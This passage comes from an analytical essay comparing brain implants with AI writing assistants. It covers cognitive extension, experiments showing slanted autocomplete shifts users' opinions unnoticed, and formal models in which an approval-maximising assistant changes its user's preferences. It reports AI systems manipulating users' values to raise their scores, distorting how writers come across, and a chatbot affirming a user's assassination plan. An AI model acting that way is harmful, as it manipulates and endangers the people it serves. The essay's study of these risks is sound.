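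The review includes the interviews that Gilbert, de Haan, Kögel and their colleagues conducted, so it does not independently confirm their findings. Of the 36 studies, 26 were about deep brain stimulation and 19 about Parkinson's disease. Very few covered devices that use AI. The reviewers say that no study looked beyond a year, presumably meaning that none followed the same people for longer, since some of de Haan's patients had their only interview more than seven years after surgery.

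Feeling that an influence is one's own doesn't show that it is good, or even that one is in control. For example, the man with the spinal injury sometimes said a movement was his own when it was the opposite of what he had intended.

### AI as an extension of the mind

One reason to expect similar effects from AI is that some AI systems may be parts of their users' minds. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* defines a cognitive extender as an external physical or virtual element that is coupled to a person to enable or improve her thinking. Under this definition, she must lose at least all of its benefit when it is absent. She loses more if her own skill has declined while she used it, which leaves her worse off than before she had it.

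They explain the idea with machine translation. Someone who gives a system a whole novel and gets back a finished translation has outsourced the job. If she studies the result and learns better ways to translate, she has internalised what the system did and may no longer need it. But if she works through the text with the system, leaving it the easy sentences and correcting the ones it tends to get wrong, it extends her, and the two may translate better together than either could alone.

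By this definition, a deep brain stimulator is not an extender. Hernández-Orallo and Vold exclude drugs and other interventions that act on the brain, because an extender has to do its part of the thinking outside the head. So a stimulator that lifts a patient's mood is a different kind of thing from a chatbot that helps a user plan her week. Leggett's warning system comes closer to being an extender, because it gave her information she used to make decisions, and she lost that benefit when she lost the device.

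They also say that an extender's lack of autonomy is crucial, because a system that acts independently is a collaborator or a replacement. The same assistant may qualify as an extender when it suggests the end of a sentence, but it does not when it answers email while its user is asleep.

Being extended by an AI system also has a drawback for the user. If the system counts as part of her, she is plausibly responsible for what it does, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that companies could use this to shift blame to users. Similarly, on the one-agent view, patient X had no grounds for complaint against her device. *Artificial intelligence and human enhancement* suggests that AI may let people behave as if their natural intelligence had improved, which describes the benefit without saying that their minds have grown.

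According to New Scientist, Clark does not think extending the mind is inherently good or bad. He thinks handing over some mental work can lead people to hand over more. He also worries that people who extend their minds into generative AI and other online services will be vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

A stronger claim comes from Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, who draws on Clark's work from 1998 and 2025. Zhao argues that an AI system can begin by modelling how a person thinks and end up constituting part of her thinking. This requires three conditions:

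- **Bidirectional adaptation:** The system learns how this particular user decides, and she changes how she thinks in ways that depend on this particular system. Zhao proposes a minimum of six months.
- **Functional equivalence:** In blind tests, people cannot tell the system's output from hers. It also copes with new situations, and its internal structure corresponds to hers.
- **Causal coupling:** What the system does has real consequences that feed back to her.

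Zhao expresses the mutual adaptation as

I(H; A) > τ

Here H is the state of the person's thinking, A is the state of the AI system, and τ is the threshold. I is the mutual information between H and A, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it does not show who influences whom. A disciple who adopts every opinion of his guru has high mutual information with him, but nobody would say that the guru has become part of the disciple's mind. Applying the formula therefore requires separate evidence that the system has also adapted to the user.

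The argument also assumes that a feature of a mental function matters only if it shows in behaviour. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, may accept this. Adams and Aizawa would not, since they think it also matters how a process gets its content. For Zhao, as for Clark and Chalmers, it does not matter whether the system feels like part of the user.

Some of Zhao's evidence does not bear on the main claim. On a benchmark of 84 tasks, AI agents' completion rate was 16 to 23 percentage points higher when they had written instructions based on human expertise. This shows that expert instructions help AI systems, but not that any expert's thinking takes place in one. Zhao also thinks an agent that answers colleagues and approves requests on a worker's behalf can meet all three conditions, but by Hernández-Orallo and Vold's standard, the worker has outsourced those tasks.

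### Experiments on unnoticed influence

Experiments have tested whether AI assistants change what people write and think, whether or not the assistants are part of anyone's mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on the early large language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For 508 participants, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other 491, that it is bad.

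Another 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The average opinion in each assisted group differed from the control group's by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Convenience explains part of the effect, which was largest among people who wrote quickly, but the effect was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions.

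In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of participants with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The effect on attitudes was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average participant with the favourable assistant had a more positive view of social media than about 59 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant had no effect.

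Few participants seemed to notice the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not "reasonable and balanced". But the question covered both qualities at once, so some participants may have said yes because the suggestions were reasonable, even if they had noticed the slant.

It is harder to tell whether participants misjudged the assistant's influence on them. About 34 per cent of those who shared its view, and 20 per cent of those who did not, said the assistant had affected their thinking and argument. The share who called social media good rose by only 10 percentage points, so most of those who changed their answer could have been among the people who admitted being influenced. We cannot tell from the averages whether the people who denied any influence were wrong.

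Zhao cites this experiment as a sign of deep coupling between people and AI, but mistakenly says it used ChatGPT. The average participant finished in about six minutes, while Zhao's own conditions require six months. Zhao concedes that anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see, might explain the result instead.

The researchers later tested more contentious topics, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of its bias.

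*Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a second-hand summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, reports a shift of roughly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. It also reports that warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference. The summary does not say how widely the answers varied, so this figure cannot be compared with the effect sizes from 2023.

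An AI system's influence can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for men and women before and after getting recommendations from an AI system. The experiment randomly assigned them recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them or did neither. Recommendations that reinforced stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped, and those that challenged stereotypes reversed the bias, with a very large effect (partial η² = 0.60). But participants could see the recommendations while making their second set of choices, so the result shows how readily people follow recommendations, not whether their own views changed.

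In most of these experiments, researchers slanted the assistant on purpose, so the results show that an assistant can influence its users but don't measure how much an ordinary one does. *Reactive Writers* (2026) argues that supposedly neutral models also have systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to offer.

### Electric current and reasons

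The most important difference between a stimulator and an assistant is how they influence people. An electric current can make a patient hopeful without giving her a reason to hope. An assistant uses words, so its user can ask whether they are true. If it suggests that social media helps lonely people find friends, she can think of people she knows, look for research, or ask for the opposing argument. If she changes her mind because the argument is good, the assistant has not wronged her, even if she later forgets where the argument came from.

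This advantage depends on her weighing the words. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments fully explain their results, because participants leaned towards the assistant's view from their first sentence, and persuasion by argument should build up gradually. That is weak evidence, since most posts were only about five sentences long and one good argument can work at once. But the researchers also suggest another explanation, based on the theory that people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A woman who has just accepted a sentence praising social media may take it as a sign of what she believes, in which case the words would have changed her opinion without serving as a reason for it.

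*Reactive Writers* describes a related change. Writers using an opinionated assistant moved from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the ones it showed them. A writer can judge every suggestion carefully and still leave out an objection she would have remembered if she had started with an empty page.

Even if the warnings in the later experiments failed, users could still have reasoned about the suggestions. But the failure would mean that knowing about an influence isn't enough to resist it. Patient 07 likewise knew her stimulation had gone up and still set out on her long walk.

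Doctors can turn down a patient's stimulation and ask her again, but nobody can return an AI user to her unassisted state to hear what she would have thought. Closing an assistant does not remove the opinions it has encouraged. Participants in the 2023 experiment took the survey after they had finished writing, and their attitudes still differed from the control group's. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reported that the team did not yet know how long such effects last.

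Researchers can partly make up for this by randomly assigning thousands of people to different assistants, which they could never do with brain surgery. They then learn how much an assistant changes opinions on average, but not whether it changed any particular person's. Implant studies, by contrast, describe individual lives in detail, but often have no comparison group and fewer than 20 patients.

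The seizure-warning device resembles an AI assistant more closely than a stimulator does, because it only gave people information. Leggett and Patient 3 both felt changed by it, so information alone may change how someone sees herself, at least when it concerns something as important to her as her next seizure.

### Patients and ordinary users

People who have a stimulator implanted have usually been ill for years and have tried other treatments. Doctors record their symptoms before the operation, explain the risks, ask for their consent and see them again afterwards. A writing assistant takes a few seconds to switch on, and nobody records the user's opinions beforehand or asks her three months later whether she has changed.

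An AI assistant's user also has less to gain than a patient does. A patient may reasonably accept a good deal of change to escape an illness like Adrian's, but saving ten minutes on an email doesn't justify much change in the user. The contrast is smaller for users who are ill. *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, by Vold and Hernández-Orallo, considers what AI extenders could mean for mental health.

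A user can stop using an AI assistant without surgery, so a change she dislikes is less serious. Heinrichs and colleagues note that manufacturers often stop supporting external tools for thinking, and that this doesn't raise the serious moral problems it does with implants. That is true of most software today. It would be less true for someone who relied on an assistant for work she could no longer do alone, the kind of dependence Clark worries about. Hernández-Orallo and Vold go further and argue that nobody should take away part of a user's extended mind because she can no longer afford it. But most people who lost an AI assistant would lose much less than Leggett, who lost her protection against seizures.

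Relatives and friends are also less likely to notice an assistant's influence than an implant's. Adrian's wife knew that he had a stimulator and when it was switched on, so she had some idea of what might have changed him. A friend who receives a message may not know that an assistant helped to write it.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers judge people who write with AI. In the study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI assistance, and 11,091 others judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs were assisted. With AI, the writers came across as more opinionated, more competent, more positive and more socially privileged. A reader who knows someone only through AI-assisted messages starts with a distorted picture of that person, and may never notice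 if the person changes.

### Clinical targets and user approval

A stimulator usually has a medical purpose that someone other than the patient can check. Doctors can measure whether a patient with Parkinson's disease walks better or a patient's depression score has fallen. But the company behind an AI assistant may care more about whether people like its replies, accept its suggestions and keep using it. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that an extender which watches its user to find the most effective interventions could become a sophisticated means of manipulation.

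Röttger's experiment shows that users can approve of text that misrepresents them. Writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, but they still preferred the assisted text, even when told about the distortions. The researchers also trained reward models, which score possible texts so that a system can favour the higher-scoring ones. These models reduced the distortions that writers objected to, but users then accepted the text less often. In a further test with 8,798 readers, the more the AI distorted, the more readers trusted the assisted writers and the more the text persuaded them.

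The writers were not necessarily making a mistake. A man may dislike what retouching did to his nose and still choose the retouched photograph because he looks better in it overall. But a company that judged its assistant only by what people accept would tend to keep the distortions, and could truthfully say that its users prefer the assistant's versions.

A stimulator that adjusted itself to maximise the German patient's well-being ratings would have gone past the 3 volts he and his neurologist had agreed on.

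Clinical targets can also be poor. For example, ordinary sadness might raise the same brain signal that an implant targets. Doctors may also overlook harms that their scales don't measure. But a doctor can at least compare the target with the purpose the patient agreed to, while many people start using an AI assistant without a purpose definite enough for that comparison.

### Ownership and lasting change

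The experiments are good evidence that AI systems, like the implants, can change people's judgements without most of them recognising the cause. Röttger's results also suggest that people's approval of an influence is weak evidence that it serves them well. There is much less evidence that people come to experience AI as part of themselves.

The survey in the 2023 experiment included a question about whether the assistant had understood what participants wanted to say, but none about whether the finished text felt like their own. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, told AIhub that writing with an assistant feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid". This is plausible, but it is a researcher's remark, not a measurement. The preference Röttger and colleagues found doesn't measure whether people feel a text is their own either, since they can prefer it because it is better written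 than what they would have produced.

Other claims about ownership are still conjectures. Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, suggests that people may mistake the clarity of an AI system's answer for their own understanding, but has no data on AI users. The suggestion draws on an earlier finding that searching the internet leads people to overestimate their own knowledge. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), partly using imagined future systems, considers whether generative AI could make people's drawing and writing less authentic or alienate people from what they make.

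Chatbots also reply to their users, which none of the implants did. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that a chatbot is both a tool for thinking and something like another person, who can confirm what the user believes. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow after spending weeks telling his chatbot companion, Sarai, that he was a trained assassin who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot had replied that he was "well trained" and that his plan was viable.

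Leggett sometimes spoke of her device as if it were a partner, but it could not tell her that she was right. Osler argues that delusions like Chail's can be spread across a person and an AI system, with each adding to what the other contributes. But Chail had a clinical diagnosis of delusions and hallucinations, and nobody can know what he would have done without the chatbot. His case shows that a chatbot can encourage a delusion, but not how often this happens or whether it could happen to someone who was well.

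Researchers also lack evidence on whether years of using an assistant change a person's character, or whether losing one could cause grief like Leggett's. The experiments with writing assistants lasted minutes, while some implant patients had lived with their devices for years. Researchers could ask new users and their friends to rate the users' character before they start using an assistant, and then repeat the ratings for a year or more. They could also take the assistant away for a few weeks and ask the users which of their recent opinions they would still defend.

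## What alignment would require of an AI that works as part of its user's thinking

An assistant that changes what its user wants can leave her entirely satisfied with it. Its makers therefore have to decide whether it should serve the wishes she has now, the ones she had before she started using it, or the ones she would endorse on reflection. They could also aim to protect her ability to revise her values.

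### An invented example

In an invented example, a woman uses an AI assistant to help her answer requests from relatives, friends and colleagues, and each day she rates its help from 0 to 100. The assistant can frame the requests in two ways. Framing A starts from what the other person needs, and she always rates it 60. Framing B starts from what she would give up by saying yes. She finds it cold and rates it 40 on the first day, but each day of B raises her rating by 2 points until it reaches 100 on day 31 and stays there.

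Over 60 days, A scores 3,600 points. B scores 2,170 in the first 31 days and 2,900 in the other 29, for a total of 5,070, so a system that maximises her approval will choose B. But if she had kept judging B as she did on the first day, B would have scored only 2,400.

| Valuation used | A | B | Better framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers on each day | 3,600 | 5,070 | B |
| Hers on the first day, applied to all 60 | 3,600 | 2,400 | A |
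| Hers on the last day, applied to all 60 | 3,600 | 6,000 | B |

The scores don't show whether B was bad for her, because two different histories would produce the same scores. If she used to be a considerate friend and now resents every favour, most people would side with her first valuation. If she had spent years unable to refuse anybody, B may have taught her something she needed to learn.

The best argument for serving a user's present preferences is that she has to live with the answers. Overruling her on day 40 because of what she thought on day 1 would be paternalistic. But if the system scores higher when she changes, it has an incentive to change her.

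According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants generally serve the preferences they currently infer, and so fail to account for changes in the user or in society. An assistant that instead served the preferences its user had before she started using it would not be rewarded for changing them. But it would also hold her to those preferences after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

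### Formal models of preferences that an AI can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI researchers often describe a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves from one situation to another by acting and collects rewards. The rule that assigns the rewards normally stays fixed. In their model, the rule depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

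The system tries to maximise a total of the form

U = Σ Rθ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the system does, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that results. R is the reward, and θ is the cognitive state from which the person judges that step. The three rows of the table use the same formula with different values of θ: the person's state at each step, at the start, and at the end.

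Carroll and colleagues compared eight alignment targets and found that each could lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He would score the first at −100, but it would convert him, and he would then score each later one at +100. A system that maximizes his total score, judging each step by the preferences he holds at that step, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

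Serving Bob's initial preferences prevents this only if the system learns them before he comes to believe in conspiracies. If it learns his preferences afterwards, it will keep him believing and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Serving someone's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

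The system could instead serve the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows for ordinary growth, but the system would not help her develop better preferences than those. And if she has used an assistant for years, nobody can observe what she would have come to want without one.

Making the system plan less far ahead helps in some cases. In the invented example, A and B both total 1,260 after 21 days, so a system that looked only 20 days ahead would choose A. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. A system serving the person's present preferences will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and her average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it.

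But planning only for the short term creates other problems. Misleading headlines win clicks today but lose readers' trust later, so a system has to plan far enough ahead to account for that loss.

The model also applies, roughly, to systems people already use. Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems on clicks to targeting users' present preferences. They liken training chatbots on human ratings to targeting final preferences, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

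Their own proposal is more cautious. A system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no system, judged by every valuation she could come to hold. It must then choose from the options that pass this test, rejecting any option if another passing one is at least as good by every valuation and better by at least one.

Suppose the woman would value a day without the assistant at 50 points, whatever she thought of B. Using B for all sixty days fails the test because it is worth 2,400 on her first valuation, while sixty days without the assistant are worth 3,000. Thirty days of A and thirty of B would pass, with exactly 3,000, but thirty days of B are enough to raise her rating of it to 100. The rule ensures that she is no worse off than without an assistant, but it doesn't stop the assistant from changing her values. If she valued a day without the assistant at 70,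 neither framing would pass, and the assistant would have to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between caution, which may leave a system idle, and contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. But unlike a friend, an AI system may advise hundreds of thousands of people at once, and the company that runs it may earn money when they come back.

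### Reflection and the capacity to revise one's values

The woman's considered view seems a better target than whatever she happens to think on a given day, but she has to form that view at some particular time, with the values she has then. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose judging a whole course of events by how dissatisfied the person would be with it, given her preferences at the end. B would do very well on this test because she gives it full marks by day 60, but a manic patient might approve of his mania in the same way.

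Kanwal and Tran rely on more than endorsement. They would also limit how far and how quickly a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. In the invented example, the baseline could be a user who sees only framing A, so her valuation of B stays at 40. The gap between the baseline and actual valuations grows from zero on day 1 to 60 points on day 31, and the daily gaps add up to 2,670 over all 60 days.

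A speed limit would probably not stop B, because 2 points a day looks harmless, but B would reach a 20-point limit on the gap on day 11. Kanwal and Tran describe their formula as a speed limit, but it restricts the size of the gap on any given day, so it would do more to catch slow drift than their description suggests.

Much depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. They concede that doing nothing is a poor baseline when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. If the woman could never refuse anyone, a good friend might have urged her to think about her own time, and B might be much like that advice.

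A fairer test would have her reflect under different conditions. Somebody could show her both framings of the same new request, give her the best case for each, and ask her to choose before she starts using the assistant and again some weeks later. If she gave the same answer both times, that would be stronger evidence than a single answer given after 60 days of B. If her answers differed, they could at least ask her what had changed her mind.

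Preserving a person's capacity to revise her values is a more modest target, and it does not require anyone to know which valuation is correct. Kanwal and Tran recommend that a system unsure of what someone wants should keep her options open, including her ability to go on developing her beliefs and preferences. By this standard, B has done the woman less damage if she can still see the case for A on day 60 and go back to it than if the other person's needs no longer occur to her.

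Preserving her capacity to revise can't be the only target, since useless advice would leave all her options open. People also have good reasons to close off some options, as when they marry or make a promise, and the Dutch patient gave up his power to decide so that he could move. The capacity to revise therefore works better as a limit on how the assistant serves her present preferences. If she could return to A and still preferred B, the assistant should use B, but it should not keep her approval by making A harder for her to imagine.

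### One joint system or two separate parties

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that alignment is a property of the person and the AI together, rather than of the AI alone. It says the two increasingly form one cognitive system, and that the way to keep this system safe is "co-regulation", in which each constrains the other. The person sets goals, makes moral judgements and interprets the context, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives on a scale that the person could not.

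The invented example supports them. The assistant does what its makers intended, and the woman rates it honestly. An engineer who inspected only the assistant might find no fault, and an interviewer who spoke only to the woman would hear that she was satisfied. Someone would have to follow the two together over time to see the change.

Gutoreva and colleagues also argue that an AI can shape what a person notices before she begins to deliberate. They borrow the term "System 0" for this, by analogy with System 1 and System 2, psychologists' names for fast and slow thinking. If B determines which drawbacks she notices, she can't correct for that just by thinking harder about the ones she sees. Gutoreva and colleagues reject the view that well-designed human supervision is enough, because supervision breaks down once a tool starts to reshape the thinking a person needs to supervise it.

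They concede that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that there is no direct evidence yet for System 0 either. They suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, or by how far the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure would show whether the coupling is healthy, because someone who almost always follows her assistant may have a very good assistant or may have stopped questioning its suggestions.

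The opposing view is that the AI should remain a distinct agent that answers to its user. Tesink and colleagues analyse this separateness without advocating it, but the main argument for it comes from their analysis. An AI that had become part of its user might be unable to violate her rights. A client can refuse her lawyer's advice, dismiss him or sue him because he is somebody else. Tesink and colleagues also cite writers who think it useful to treat an adaptive system as an agent even if it has no mind, because its designers' intentions may be a poor guide to what it will do.

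Gutoreva could reply that calling the assistant separate doesn't give the woman the distance a client has from an adviser. She can refuse advice she recognises as advice, but if the assistant shapes how she sees the request, she may not realise that she can accept or refuse that too. Tesink and colleagues also warn that people who treat every effect of a device as outside interference will sometimes make misplaced accusations. The woman may have adopted B after thinking it through, in which case the refusals are hers.

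The user needs to be able to tell the assistant's contributions from her own, and she needs someone other than herself or the assistant to be accountable for the assistant's contributions. Neither requires the assistant to be a distinct agent. People can refuse a pill, which is not an agent, and Patient X could have a complaint against the people who built and programmed her stimulator even if the device was not an agent.

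Co-regulation also needs some separation, because a person and an AI can constrain each other only if they remain distinct. Gutoreva and colleagues want AI systems to show where their information comes from, communicate uncertainty, make it easy to compare sources, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high. These measures help a person keep some distance from the system. So an evaluator could study the person and the AI together while the law held the company responsible for its part.

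There is still disagreement about whether it is acceptable for a user to lose the ability to tell which thoughts began with the AI. For Gutoreva, this could be acceptable if the user and the AI regulated themselves well as a joint system, but a defender of distinct agency would object that the user has lost her means of refusing. Until somebody can measure how well such a system regulates itself, it is safer to design for the second view.

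### Limits on adaptation and fresh consent

Some of what clinicians already do for people whose devices can change them could carry over to AI assistants. One practice is to set limits in advance, such as the daily cap on the stimulator of the American woman with depression. That cap limited what the device did but did not directly limit how much she changed.

A similar cap might let an assistant use framing B only every other day. If using framing A on the other days did not undo the effect, the woman's rating of B would still reach 100, but after about 60 days instead of 30. Limiting how much her values change would work better in principle, but someone would have to keep measuring them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that the way researchers ask about preferences helps shape the answers, so the measurements could influence her too.

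A more practical limit would be a list of what the assistant may adapt without asking. It might adjust the length and tone of its answers and its choice of examples, but not what it counts as a reason for or against a request. This would disadvantage users whom a larger change would help, such as a woman who can't say no. Nobody knows where to set a numerical limit. Kanwal and Tran leave its size, the measure of change and the baseline to future research.

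Doctors normally need a patient's consent again before they significantly change the agreed treatment, as when patient X's stimulation was changed. Similarly, the assistant would need to ask its user before switching from A to B.

The woman's answer would depend on when the assistant asked. On the first day she rates B at 40 and would probably refuse, but after a month of B she would agree gladly. The assistant should therefore ask before she has tried the new framing, explain how it might affect her, and offer a trial with a fixed end. When the trial ends, the assistant should return to A unless she chooses B again.

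Frequent requests for permission would annoy people, who would soon agree without reading them. Gradual adaptation is even harder to handle, because the AI's strategy may not clearly change on any one day. Regular reviews would work better for that than a request for every adjustment. Waiting for permission is at least less dangerous than it would be for an implant responding to a seizure, since most messages can wait a minute.

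There is little evidence that such consent would protect AI users. Warnings about bias reportedly made no meaningful difference in the autocomplete experiments. But a warning differs from a chance to refuse, and researchers could compare their effects.

### Records, observers and time away

The epilepsy patients whose implants stored their brain activity could look at the recordings with their doctors. An AI assistant could similarly keep a dated record of changes to its model, its standing instructions and what it remembers about the user. It could also ask her a few questions about what matters to her, save the answers in her own words, and ask the same questions again every few months.

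This record would show the woman that her approval of B rose from 40 to 100 after the assistant introduced it, and she could read what she used to think without relying on her memory. The record wouldn't prove that B caused the rise, because she might also have changed jobs or quarrelled with her sister. It also wouldn't show whether the change was good.

The main drawback of keeping a record of how someone's values have changed is the risk to her privacy. Employers, advertisers and an estranged husband might want to see it. The user could keep it on her own device and decide who sees it. A company may also know when it updated a model without knowing how the update changed the model's advice. No one has tested whether such records would help people notice an assistant's influence.

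Other people could help by noticing changes that the user misses. The relatives whom Boulicault and colleagues interviewed valued being part of the team in stimulation trials and wanted more access to the data. The woman's friends might tell her that she now turns everyone down. But they benefit from her favours, so they have an interest in framing A.

An independent auditor would have no such interest. The auditor could also compare thousands of users and find a general drift towards B that no circle of friends would detect. It would still take friends to notice what had happened to this particular woman.

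Observation can also strain relationships. A friend who asks a user whether a refusal came from her or from her assistant may insult her, as the husband did when he asked his angry wife whether her stimulator was on. The clinical evidence is also thin, since Boulicault's team contacted twelve eligible patients and only seven took part. For AI assistants, researchers would first have to find out whether friends can recognise an influence they may not know exists.

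Periods without the system are harder to adapt from the clinic because closing an assistant doesn't undo its influence. The woman might keep rating B at 100 throughout a month without her assistant. The month would mainly show whether she could still answer requests alone, and other people would have more chance to influence her.

Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study that comes closest to testing this. Before the 2018 American elections, researchers had some people stop using Facebook. These people followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So time away from a social network can change people's attitudes, but a break from an assistant may not do the same.

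A break would inconvenience most users somewhat, but someone who relies on an assistant to write despite a disability could lose her job or her main way of talking to people, so forcing her to take one would be cruel. She could instead switch for a while to an assistant that frames things differently. She would learn less about what she can do unaided, but she might notice the first assistant's habits more easily.

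### Withdrawal of a model people reason with

Leggett lost her implant when its maker ran out of money. AI companies withdraw models much more often, usually because they have newer ones. OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August 2025, and users campaigned under the name Keep4o to keep it. The company retired the model in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 people, according to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026).

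A replacement model may perform as well as its predecessor on every test and still disrupt its users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that people develop stable ways of using a particular model, and that these may not transfer to its successor. Someone who has learned how one model responds to her half-formed ideas may have to learn this again with the next. The study also cites an argument that ending a model is a kind of "dispossession" that existing law and ethics do not adequately address.

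Some users lose more than a way of working when an AI service closes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* also describes research on the closure of Soulmate AI, a companion service, which users interpreted as anything from a technical disappearance to the death of a person.

One objection is that a company can't run every old model forever, and that strong attachment to a chatbot may be a reason to end the relationship. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can exploit emotional attachment, but they criticize institutions for treating users' accounts of their loss as evidence of dependency rather than as testimony. They think anyone who wants to override a person's account of her own experience should first show good reason to.

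A person's account of a loss can be accurate and also be evidence of dependence. Leggett depended on her implant, and nobody thought this made her loss less real. Cases are harder when the system helped create the user's wish to keep it. If an assistant has spent a year learning how to win its user's approval, her reluctance to give it up is weaker evidence that it serves her well, but she needs just as much notice and help if it is withdrawn.

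Rules against dependence can cause abrupt losses. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann report that major platforms responded by removing companion functions, which cut millions of users off from their past interactions. Such rules could require a transition period for existing users.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the Keep4o protests, suggests archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Public protest was the only response left to users, who felt unable to leave because ChatGPT was central to their work or study and they did not believe their companion could exist on another company's platform.

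An archive may not help everyone. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed discussions on Reddit, found that people who believed the company had trapped an intact companion behind new restrictions made prolonged attempts to rescue it. Those who thought the companion itself had changed for good grieved and looked back on the relationship. Saved conversations might comfort the people who are grieving but encourage the others to keep attempting a rescue.

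Much of this evidence comes from people who were upset enough to protest or post in public, so it can't show how many of the 800,000 suffered serious harm. The proposed remedies also still need testing. A company could test one by randomly varying how much notice users get and then asking them how well they adapted.

Someone who mainly reasons with a model would probably benefit most from a period in which she could use the old and new models side by side. The company would have to pay for computing and security for both, and it should shorten the period if the old model proved dangerous. The user could give both models the same problems and rebuild her methods before the old one disappeared. The woman with the requests might then notice, perhaps for the first time, that her old assistant had always begun with what she would have to give up if she said yes.
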